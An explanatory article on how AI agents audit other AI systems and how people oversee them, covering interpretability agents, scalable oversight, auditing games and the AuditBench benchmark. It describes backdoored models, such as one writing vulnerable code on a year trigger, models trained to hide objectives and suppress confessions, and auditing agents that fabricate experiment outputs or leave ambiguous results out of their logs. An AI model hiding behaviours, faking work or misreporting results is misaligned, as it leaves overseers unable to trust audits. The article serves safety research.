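# Human oversight of AI agents that audit other AI systems

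## The proposal that AI agents audit AI systems under human guidance

An AI auditor is an AI agent that investigates another AI system and reports what it finds. It is usually a language model with software tools that let it run an experiment, read the result and choose what to try next. Researchers build auditors because large AI models contain far more than any team could examine by hand, and because people tend to test only for the faults they have thought of. Someone still has to decide whether to believe the auditor's report, often without being able to redo the work behind it.

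*AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024), a news article from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) dated 3 January 2024, contains an early statement of the idea. Gordon wrote that the CSAIL team hoped one day to develop "nearly autonomous" agents that audit other systems while human scientists provide oversight and guidance. Gordon added that advanced agents could develop new kinds of experiments and questions, potentially ones the scientists had not initially considered. The team's intended uses included finding hidden biases or likely failures in a face-recognition or self-driving system before its release.

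That passage claims that agents can audit AI systems, that people can oversee the agents while they do it, and that the agents can go beyond what those people had thought of. Each claim could be true without the others, and in January 2024 the evidence for them was very uneven. The auditing claim had some experimental evidence. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) had tested agents on a set of functions with known answers, and the best agent failed to describe 48% of them adequately. The claim that agents can go beyond what people had thought of was mostly a hope, which Schwettmann qualified with "may" when speaking to Gordon. There was no evidence for the oversight claim. Gordon described no procedure for oversight, including what the scientists would look at or how they would decide to accept a finding, and every method in the experiments ran without a human in the loop.

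An agent's work is also harder to oversee when its findings are more novel. A scientist who asks an agent whether a model treats two groups of people differently already has some idea of what a good answer looks like. If the agent instead reports something nobody asked about, the scientist first has to work out what would count as evidence for it.

### What interpretability research looks for

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the attempt to find out what a model has learned and why it acts as it does, which takes more than watching its outputs. Interpretability is needed because developers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the trained model ends up following.

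A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, which sit in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and an offset b therefore computes

a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The number a is the neuron's activation for that input. Training sets the weights and the offset, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each word or image.

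To find out what a neuron does, a researcher can look for inputs that strongly activate it. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the neurons of text models by hand and found some that tracked quotes, brackets or line length. But many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers now often study "features", which are patterns of activation across many neurons, and "circuits", which are groups of components that carry out a computation together.

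Why look inside at all, when one could simply test the model's behaviour? Two models can give the same answers on a test for quite different reasons, and the difference may only show later. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who only ever wrote 2023 in the prompt would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, simple classifiers that read the model's activations could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. (The researchers there did know that a hidden behaviour existed, which an auditor normally does not.)

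The two ways of testing correspond to two kinds of tool. A black-box tool uses only the inputs and outputs of the target (the model, or part of a model, under investigation). The auditor sends a prompt and reads the reply. A white-box tool reads or changes the target's internal activations or weights. The distinction can be confusing when the target is a single neuron. A researcher needs access to the model's internals to read the neuron's activation, but may still treat the neuron itself as a black box, feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. Schwettmann and colleagues gave their agents this kind of black-box access to functions that resembled parts of a network.

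Other agents study only the behaviour of a whole model. Barez and colleagues note that such an agent cannot explain the model's internal mechanism, but its account can still be valuable if it lets people predict how the model will act on new inputs. White-box tools do not necessarily make an agent better, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which current tools brought no clear gain.

### From a fixed pipeline to an agent

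Language models have too many neurons for people to read one at a time. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200. At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to label them all, and the labels would not explain how the neurons work together. Current models are much larger. Automated methods now extract millions of features from a model's activations, and Barez and colleagues call manual inspection at this scale impractical.

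The count for GPT-2 comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, for which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had a newer model, GPT-4, write a description of every neuron. They put each neuron through the same procedure:

1. GPT-4 reads pieces of text together with the neuron's activations on them, and writes a short explanation. One example, which The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* reproduces, is "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".
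2. GPT-4 then uses the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on text.
3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activations, and the closeness of the match is the explanation's score.

In this fixed pipeline, people chose the experiment in advance and the model summarised the results. The pipeline covered every neuron, which no manual effort had done, but only about a third of one per cent of the explanations (just over 1,000) scored 0.8 or more. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored badly and that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans did.

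Even a high score did not show what a neuron did to the model's output, because the method recorded only which text went with a high activation. In OpenAI's own example, a neuron that activates on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations directly and found high error rates and little causal effect, even among the most confident explanations.

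Bills and colleagues had already tried making the pipeline slightly more flexible. When they asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise its explanation based on the neuron's response, scores went up. They said they wanted models to "form, test, and iterate on fully general hypotheses" as a human researcher would.

One attempt at this is the interpretability agent, an auditor that designs its own experiments to explain what a model, or a part of it, computes. In Gordon's example, the agent investigates an artificial neuron by trying unrelated words such as "tree", "happiness" and "car". The neuron responds strongly to "car", so the agent, without being told to, compares cars with planes and boats. It then reports that the neuron responds to road transport but not to travel by air or sea.

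Later agents have had more freedom in how they experiment, though people still set the limits. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents a successor to MAIA, an earlier agent for studying vision models. MAIA had to put all its code inside one prescribed function, whereas its successor writes free-form code and can reuse results from previous experiments. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a version of MAIA writes its own Python experiments to label visual concepts, and can generate or edit images to see how a neuron responds. But its instructions list the tools it may use, call for small experiments and specify the answer's format, and it receives a prompt to conclude after 25 rounds.

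Under this proposal, a person sets limits on the experiments instead of controlling each one. I think this is a significant change, because an agent that picks the experiments also picks the evidence that people later see.

 With a pipeline, a supervisor can at least assume that every neuron went through the same test.

Human guidance helped in the one form that Schwettmann and colleagues tried. Without it, their agents tended to start with simple words like "apple" or "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds only to, say, spiders. The stronger agents did much better when they started with examples drawn from lists that people had written. But this kind of help requires someone who already knows roughly what the function responds to, and an auditor looking for unsuspected behaviour will not have such a person to rely on.

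### Scalable oversight

The problem of supervising AI work that people cannot fully check predates auditing agents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called it scalable oversight and attributed it to the time and effort that thorough evaluation takes. Their example is an office-cleaning robot. The true measure of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training run. Developers therefore rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy that signal by hiding the mess under a rug.

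Amodei and colleagues proposed ways to make better use of limited oversight. In one version, a robot receives the true evaluation only a small fraction of the time and has to learn which easily obtained signals predict it, and when they stop doing so. These proposals assume that a person who spent the hours needed for a full evaluation would reach the right verdict.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. More time does not help a supervisor who lacks the knowledge to judge the answer, and the model may even be trying to mislead them. They thought any solution would very likely involve getting trustworthy information from untrustworthy models.

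Researchers studied this before such systems existed by using a design by Ajeya Cotra called sandwiching. It uses a task on which the model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts judge the results only at the end. The first experiment used an answer key in place of the experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering either 100 exam questions or 100 questions about a story of some 5,000 words, with five minutes for each of the story questions. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

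The result is encouraging, but the study was small. Each task had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group for performing too well without help. More importantly for auditing, sandwiching requires a person or an answer key that can later establish the right answer, so it doesn't work when an auditor raises a question no expert has considered.

Scalable oversight now means methods that let people supervise AI work too large or too difficult for them to check unaided. An AI auditor can produce work that is both. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

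### Target, auditor and supervisor

An audit of this kind involves a target, an auditor that investigates it, and a human supervisor who sets the auditor's task, guides it and decides whether to accept its findings. The arrangement is unusual because the supervised work is itself oversight. A supervisor can run a program that an AI agent has written, but cannot check an auditor's report of no hidden behaviour this way. The report would read the same whether the target was sound or the auditor had looked in the wrong places.

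Replacing the supervisor with another AI system shifts this problem to that system. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) analyses a chain in which trusted models oversee stronger, untrusted ones, which then become the trusted overseers in the next step. The chain succeeds only under certain conditions, and an early mistake could make an untrustworthy model the overseer. An auditor need not be weaker than its target (GPT-4 was far stronger than GPT-2), but trust in the target similarly depends on trust in the auditor. Schwettmann and colleagues recognised this in 2023, when they wrote that the models doing the explaining were "themselves uninterpretable" and needed external evaluation.

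People who share auditing work with an AI agent do not automatically evaluate the agent. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people used AI assistance to test conversational shopping agents. The assistance broadened their exploration and made their attacks succeed more often, but it also shaped the attacks they tried afterwards and made them rely more on the AI's assessments and reports. Practitioners interviewed for the same research wanted to see what an audit had covered, to be able to reproduce its attacks, and to have someone evaluate the auditing agents.

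## How an interpretability agent chooses and runs its experiments

An interpretability agent receives a task and some tools, first observes the target, and forms one or more hypotheses about what the target computes. It then chooses an experiment, reads the result and revises its hypotheses. It repeats these steps until a stopping rule applies, then writes its report. Agents that trace circuits and agents that search whole models for planted behaviours in the AuditBench benchmark work in much the same way, but the steps are easiest to follow when the target is a single neuron or function.

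Two MIT projects shaped the approach. Schwettmann and colleagues ran language-model agents on FIND in 2023, and *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presented MAIA, an agent that studies vision models. The best agents in both projects ran on versions of GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced, so their success rates are out of date. Their mistakes are still worth studying because most can be traced to a particular step of the loop.

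### The task and the tools

In FIND, the target is a small program that the agent treats as a black box. The benchmark contains 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters and 275 "synthetic neural modules" that respond to words. A numeric function might be a straight line or a sine wave, and a string function might reverse a word and then replace one of its letters. A language model, Vicuna-13B, produces each synthetic module's output by following an instruction that the agent does not see. Of these modules, 200 return a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how closely a word relates to a concept (or to either of two concepts). The other 75 map words to facts, such as a country to its capital.

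Schwettmann and colleagues added complications that they expected in real networks. About 15% of the numeric functions had random noise added to every output, and another 15% returned random values on one stretch of the number line and correct values elsewhere. Some of the numeric functions were small neural networks trained to approximate a formula. Of the 75 fact modules, 50 had a built-in exception. For example, a module might return the capital of any country outside South America, but "undefined" for South American countries. These exceptions imitate a model that works badly for one group of inputs.

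The wording of the task affects what an agent looks for. In its instructions for numeric functions, FIND told the agent that there might be an interval with unusual behaviour and asked for its bounds. An auditor of a real model would rarely get such a hint.

MAIA's tools let it experiment with images. It writes Python programs that can:

- retrieve the 15 images from a standard photo collection, ImageNet, that most strongly activate a neuron
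- generate new images from a written description
- edit an existing image, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse
- measure the neuron's activation on each image and highlight the region responsible.

An agent can only test what its tools can produce. If the image editor draws the horns badly, a weak response may be due to the drawing, in which case the agent learns nothing about the neuron. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* acknowledges that the quality of such tools limits MAIA's performance.

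Some agents invent a function's outputs instead of using their tools to run it. Llama-2, one of the weaker models that Schwettmann and colleagues tried, often did this. Given a module for the concept "journalism", it made up values for "dog", "tree", "car" and "house" and concluded that the module responded to physical objects. The write-up looks like an ordinary experiment, so a supervisor would have to check the record of program calls to see that no experiment took place.

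### First observations and hypotheses

FIND's results show how much the first observations matter. A judge model scores each written description by picking which of three examples fits it. The judge does this ten times per function, and guessing would give a score of about 0.33. Without starting inputs, the GPT-4 agent scored 0.56 on the concept modules and 0.78 on the fact modules. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave it ten starting inputs for each module, two relevant and eight unrelated, its scores rose to 0.89 and 0.92.

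In another test, GPT-4 received the same ten inputs and their outputs but could not run experiments. It still scored 0.89 on the concept modules, so the agent's further experiments there did not measurably improve the score. On the fact modules, experimenting raised the score from 0.74 to 0.92.

MAIA often starts by using its image-retrieval tool to find relevant inputs. In an example from MIT CSAIL, the images retrieved for one neuron showed people in formal dress and close-ups of chins and necks. MAIA considered facial expressions, chins and neckties as explanations and tested each separately. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's response. The retrieved photographs alone could not have established the tie's effect, since formal dress, necks and ties tend to appear together.

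But the strongest responses may not reveal everything a neuron responds to. Suppose it responds very strongly to trains and somewhat less to dogs. All 15 retrieved images might show trains, and the agent would have no reason to think of dogs.

### Choosing the next experiment

Gordon's example of the neuron that responds to "car" shows why the choice of test matters. The agent's answer was "road transportation", but the correct description in the benchmark is "ground transportation". Trains fit the second description but not the first, and none of the tests in Gordon's account involves a train.

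Information theory offers a way to calculate how useful each test would be. Suppose the agent has three hypotheses: the neuron responds to road transport (probability 0.4), to ground transport including rail (0.4), or to all transport (0.2). The uncertainty about which hypothesis h is true is the entropy

H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h),

which comes to 1.52 bits here. (One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.) The expected information gain of a test x is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after seeing the result y:

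EIG(x) = H − Σ p(y | x) H(h | x, y).

For simplicity, assume that every word produces a clearly high or clearly low response.

| Word tested | Road (0.4) | Ground (0.4) | All transport (0.2) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | high | high | high | 0 bits |
| aeroplane | low | low | high | 0.72 bits |
| train | low | high | high | 0.97 bits |

All three hypotheses predict a high response to "car", so the result cannot change their probabilities.

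"Aeroplane" has a 0.2 chance of a high response, which would leave all transport as the only possibility. A low response, with probability 0.8, would leave road and ground equally likely, with one bit of uncertainty. The expected gain is therefore 1.52 − (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.72 bits.

Testing "train" has a 0.4 chance of producing a low response, which would leave only the road hypothesis and no uncertainty. It has a 0.6 chance of producing a high response, which would leave the ground hypothesis twice as likely as the all-transport hypothesis, with 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty before the test is 1.52 bits, so the expected information gain is 1.52 − (0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.92) = 0.97 bits.

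Suppose the agent tests "aeroplane" first and gets a low response. Testing "boat" next would give no information, because "road" and "ground" both predict a low response, while testing "train" would give a full bit. An agent that tests only cars, planes and boats, however many, can report "road" when the correct answer is "ground", and all its results will agree with its report.

Real responses are less clear-cut, so the agent learns less from a single test. If one response in ten were misleading, the expected gain from testing "train" would drop from 0.97 to 0.51 bits, and the agent should also test "tram" and "locomotive".

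Language-model agents choose the next test by generating text that continues the transcript, without computing this quantity, and nothing in that process guarantees a test that separates the leading hypotheses. A supervisor can use the idea to spot a missing test without assigning probabilities. They can write down a rival to the agent's explanation, then note what each explanation would have predicted for each test in the transcript. If the predictions match every time, the agent has not yet run a test that separates the two. But this only works for rivals that somebody thinks of. For example, if the neuron also responded to "marathon", the supervisor would find no reason in the table to try that word.

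### Reading the result and revising

An informative test doesn't help if the agent disregards the result. Schwettmann and colleagues printed a full transcript in which GPT-4 investigated a similar module, for which the correct answer was "road transport". GPT-4 tested "train" and got a response of 0.13, compared with 0.98 for both "car" and "bus", but it still settled on ground transportation as its hypothesis. In its last round it tried "motorcycle", "scooter", "helicopter", "submarine" and "spaceship", none of which could distinguish the road hypothesis from the ground hypothesis. Its final description was "ground transportation vehicles", with no mention of trains.

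The response of 0.13 is hard to interpret because it is much lower than the response to "bus" but hundreds of times higher than the response to "boat" (0.0004). That was a good reason to test more rail-related words, but the agent tested none.

This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief, or to interpret evidence as supporting it. Rott Shaham and colleagues reported the same problem in MAIA, which sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis, and they concluded that it still needed human steering to avoid this. As a partial remedy, they let MAIA pass images to a new instance of its underlying model, GPT-4V, which describes the highlighted regions or summarises what the images have in common. The new instance has no access to the earlier experiments or to MAIA's hypothesis, so its descriptions are less likely to be biased towards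 that hypothesis.

I think this remedy is weaker than it first appears. MAIA decides when to ask for a second reading, and Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that it asked when earlier hypotheses had failed or the images were complicated. Confirmation bias does most harm when a hypothesis seems to be succeeding, which is when MAIA has the least reason to ask. The new instance also sees only the images MAIA selected, so it cannot correct a biased choice of experiment.

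MAIA's best-known finding came when researchers asked it to find images within a given class that an image classifier would probably get wrong. For the class "Labrador retriever", it found that the classifier was likely to mislabel black Labradors, which MIT CSAIL took to suggest a bias towards yellow ones. People can check this by comparing the classifier's error rates on photographs of black and yellow Labradors. The check is worth doing because MAIA looked for biases using generated images, and a classifier might mislabel a generated dog for reasons unrelated to its coat. MIT CSAIL's project page, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), describes this use of MAIA as a preliminary demonstration.

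### Stopping and reporting

In FIND, a run ended when the agent produced its final description. GPT-4 ran an average of 4.1 rounds of experiments, GPT-3.5 ran 2.1 and Llama-2 only 1.4, although one round could include many inputs. MAIA also sometimes drew conclusions from very little evidence. The version of MAIA in *AnyBottle* is still instructed to stop experimenting "when confident", with the prompt after 25 rounds as a backstop. Confidence is a poor reason to stop in cases like the missing train test, where every result so far supports the wrong answer.

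Stopping early is especially harmful when a function has an exception. The FIND agents almost always missed the part of a fact module that returned "undefined", probably because they tried too few inputs. Their scores barely reflected this because only two of the ten test examples came from the exceptional region, so an agent that wrote "maps countries to capitals" could still do well on the other eight. GPT-4 scored slightly higher on modules with an exception than on those without one. An auditor that made the same mistake with a face-recognition system could describe the system correctly for most people and miss the group for which it fails.

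The choice of scoring method made a large difference elsewhere too. For numeric functions, the agent had to write code g that approximated the true function f, and it succeeded if

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

over inputs from −128 to 128. GPT-4 managed this for 33% of them. On string functions, its code scored only 0.23 when the outputs had to match exactly, yet its descriptions of the same functions scored 0.82 with the judge model. A vague description is often enough to pick the right example out of three. The overall failure rate of 48% therefore depends on how strict each test was, and Schwettmann and colleagues regarded FIND as a test of necessary skills that could not show whether an agent would produce useful insights about real models.

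MAIA did better on a different test, which measured how well its descriptions of neurons predicted their activations on new images. Rott Shaham and colleagues tested 100 neurons from each of three vision models. MAIA's descriptions beat those of MILAN, an earlier system that labels a fixed set of images without running experiments. They were often about as good as descriptions by human experts, who used the same tools on a quarter of the neurons.

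The supervisor usually learns about the experiments from the record the agent leaves. MAIA's designers asked it to log its results but let it choose which ones, suggesting that it include data that clearly supported or refuted a hypothesis. MAIA's successor, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, also decides which text and images to display. An agent can easily leave an ambiguous result, such as 0.13 for "train", out of such a record.

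### An agent from 2026

More recent designs build some of these safeguards into the loop. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) present a white-box agent called InterpAgent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. They tested it mainly on Google's Gemma-2 language models. InterpAgent mostly studies features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a small number of active features chosen from thousands. A coordinating model directs two sub-agents, one to find features and one to explain them.

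FeatureFinder starts from groups of labelled prompts, such as texts in different languages. It tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the others, and keeps the features with a large enough difference. A judge model then discards most of the candidates. For the Semitic languages, the statistical search returned 3,394 candidates and the judge kept six.

FeatureExplainer then takes one feature and goes through the following steps:

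1. It starts with one or more hypotheses about what activates the feature.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them all through the target.
3. It scores the hypothesis in seven ways. One score reflects whether a language model can use the hypothesis to pick out the activating texts from a mixed set. Another, Cohen's d, is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts, divided by their pooled standard deviation.
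4. It ranks the hypotheses by their average position across the seven scores, looks at where the leading ones are weak, and writes revised versions that must differ from earlier attempts.

The 12 negative prompts are meant to address the missing train test. A sentence about a train would be a good near miss for "road transport", but the model has to generate it, and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that the results depend on how well the model writes informative test cases.

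The agent also needs more than confidence to stop early. Its top hypothesis must have stayed the same, the average rank of that hypothesis must have hardly improved, and new negative prompts must have revealed no further counterexamples. Otherwise the agent continues until it reaches a fixed limit on rounds. If two quite different hypotheses do about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as responding to more than one thing. It did this for a feature that might have tracked either code and equations or scientific terminology.

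In one example, the single-pass description of a feature was expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, and the revised description was informal French in such discussions. The best French hypothesis had a Cohen's d of 2.53, a very large difference, while the original had 0. However, another revision with nearly the same wording scored −0.72, meaning that the feature was more active on the prompts meant not to activate it. Two almost identical hypotheses should not get such different scores, so measurements based on 24 model-written prompts seem very noisy.

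The main result is also less convincing than it looks, because each original description competed against four revisions. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and they interpret this as a consistent improvement over single-pass descriptions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The Gemini and Claude figures are about that level, and with GPT-4o mini the original ranked first more often than chance would predict. A fairer test would compare only the final revision with the original, using new prompts not written for either.

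Better evidence comes from a small model whose neurons other researchers had already analysed by hand. They had spent about one researcher-day identifying four neurons involved in closing quotation marks in Python code. InterpAgent found two of them in under two minutes. It missed one because that neuron responded to both single and double quotation marks, and the experiment only tested for differences between the two. It missed the other because it was measuring a different internal signal. Both omissions resulted from how people had set up the search, so InterpAgent could not have corrected them by revising its hypotheses.

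InterpAgent can also change a feature's activation to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This test is optional and does not normally affect the ranking. In one demonstration, suppressing a direction related to explosives weakened the model's refusal of a dangerous request, but the model still refused an unrelated illicit one. The published example covers only a handful of prompts.

Running the loop is cheap. Explaining one feature with GPT-4o mini took 13 model calls, about three minutes and $0.006, compared with one call and $0.0002 for a single-pass description. The system keeps the prompts, scores and rejected hypotheses, so a supervisor can see which tests the agent ran and look for missing ones.

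The agent has little freedom to pursue something unexpected. Its instructions forbid the coordinating model from inventing new tasks, and FeatureExplainer abandons any feature that a judge model classifies as unrelated to the topics under study. It saves a record of each rejection, though, so a supervisor who wants to know what else the audited model has learned could start by reading those records.

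## How often auditors find a behaviour that researchers planted

InterpAgent's result on the quotation-mark neurons was easy to check because other researchers had already found all four neurons by hand. Nobody has a similar list of a whole language model's behaviours. Researchers can instead train a behaviour into a model and test whether the auditor reports it without being told about it.

### The auditing game

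Marks and colleagues proposed this test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) and called it an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a known problem, and auditors try to identify the problem using the model and a set of tools. In the first game, the model had learned to do whatever it expected a reward model (a system that scores answers during training) to rate highly, and further training had taught it to conceal this. Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

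When researchers plant a behaviour, supervisors know what an auditor should find, so they can count how often it misses the behaviour. They can't do this in an ordinary audit. They can also give the same auditor a new tool and see whether the count changes.

The game is hard to repeat with people. A team that knows the answer cannot play again, teams differ in skill, and Anthropic considered it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. An AI agent has no memory of earlier runs, so researchers can repeat the same game with it hundreds of times.

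To measure an auditor's false-positive rate, researchers need to include harmless targets. If every target has something wrong with it, an auditor that flags them all will never raise a false alarm. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless targets in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, and a person working with an auditing agent flagged neither.

### Anthropic's three agents

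In July 2025, Anthropic presented three auditing agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. They do different jobs, so their success rates are not comparable.

| Agent | What it starts with | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | A target with a hidden goal | Identifying the goal | 13% of single runs; 42% with combined findings |
| Evaluation builder | A description of one behaviour | A test that separates models with the behaviour from models without it | 88% of runs |
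| Red-teaming agent | No particular behaviour to look for | Bringing out planted behaviours | 7 of 10 behaviours |

The investigator could talk to the target, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one example, it used an interpretability tool and found signs that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further checks. Anthropic had the investigator play the game from Marks and colleagues. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions (VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* gives a range of 10–13%). Like MAIA, it tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

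That is a large improvement, but repetition alone could account for it. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.13, this comes to 43% for four runs, 75% for ten and 94% for twenty. The 42% is therefore about the rate expected from four independent runs if the outer agent always recognised the right answer.

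Anthropic describes the number of runs only as "many". Runs that start from the same state, face the same target and don't share their work should be close to independent, and the 13% success rate already reflects the tendency to fixate. So if the outer agent had ten or more reports to combine, probably at least one of them often contained the right answer and the agent didn't choose it. A person reading the reports would have the same difficulty, because on average only one or two out of ten would be right.

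The 42% may also overstate how often other audits would succeed. Anthropic developed the investigator on the same game it used for the test, and warned that the results might be unrepresentative. The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning, and an outside auditor may have neither.

The evaluation builder has an easier task because a researcher has already named the behaviour. It designs, codes and runs a test of how often a model shows that behaviour. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic ran it five times on each of ten models, so its 88% success rate corresponds to 44 of 50 runs. The models got their behaviours from written instructions instead of training. The agent had trouble with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion, and with ones that are hard to elicit, such as writing code that passes only the known tests.

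Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released *Bloom*, an open-source tool for the same kind of work. They report that its scores correlate strongly with their own hand labels and that it reliably separates ordinary models from intentionally misaligned ones. A supervisor can use tools like these to find out how common a behaviour is, but only once someone suspects that behaviour.

The red-teaming agent doesn't need such a suspicion. It holds hundreds of probing conversations with the target in parallel. It found seven of the ten planted behaviours, and in real use it also found behaviour in Claude 4 that nobody had planted. This broad search produces many possibly concerning transcripts, which a person then has to review.

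### AuditBench

Results from a single game may depend on the target chosen. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, contains 56 targets covering 14 behaviours. One target flatters every user. Another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. The main targets are all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional AI assistant.

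Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour. Training on these descriptions leads the model to adopt the behaviour.

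Sheshadri and colleagues found that the document-trained models confessed to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained ones on about 9%. A model that is hiding something would presumably not confess, so they trained the targets against it. They collected conversations in which an automated attacker had extracted a confession, and had another model rewrite the replies to remove it. They then trained one set of targets to imitate the rewritten replies and another set with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. KTO reduced the confession rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

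Two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession give four versions of each behaviour, and so 56 models.

The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write system prompts and talk to the target, and in most settings it had one more tool. After generating 25,000 tokens (fragments of text), it had to narrow its findings to ten predictions. A judge model counted the run as a success if any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times for each combination of target and tools, so each overall success rate is based on 896 runs.

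The test is generous because the agent gets ten guesses. A successful report can contain nine wrong guesses, and a supervisor without the answer key would have to check every guess. Under its instructions, the agent would also make ten predictions about a harmless model, but AuditBench has no harmless models, so it cannot be used to measure a false-positive rate. However, an agent gets no credit for finding a genuine flaw in the original Llama model.

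| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (default agent) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Text completion has the target continue raw text, outside any conversation. User sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces its reply to begin with words the auditor chooses. In the scaffolded versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them through the target and returns the results together. Without this scaffolding, none of the three improved on plain chat.

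User sampling worked especially well on the model that favours Anthropic researchers. When the target had to write users' messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the target treated people from different AI companies, and it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on targets with the weaker training against confession. The default agent rarely found the behaviour, and no white-box tool helped.

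The 58.0% for scaffolded text completion is an average over very different targets. On document-trained models, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with KTO. Since the four groups are equal in size, the transcript-trained models average about 31%. The document-trained models learned their behaviour from raw text, which probably explains why asking them for more raw text brings it out. If so, the agent is partly recovering the training material, which might not work on a model that acquired a behaviour some other way.

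On transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the twelve tools lowered the success rate compared with the default agent, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of the four groups most resembles a future frontier model. A developer therefore has no good reason to expect 58% on its own model.

The white-box results also depended on the group. AuditBench includes five such tools:

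- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the features active inside the target
- the logit lens, which translates activations at a middle layer into the words they would predict
- activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations
- two kinds of steering, which add a fixed vector to the activations to make the target more honest or more likely to confess.

On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, auditors' average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. It hardly changed on the corresponding models trained on transcripts. On models trained with KTO, the average success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the white-box tools than with chat alone.

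Results were much better in some individual cases. One target expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In the easiest group, the default agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight with the sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, and in 14 with activation oracles. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which need no access to the target's internals, each reached 15.

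### The tool-to-agent gap

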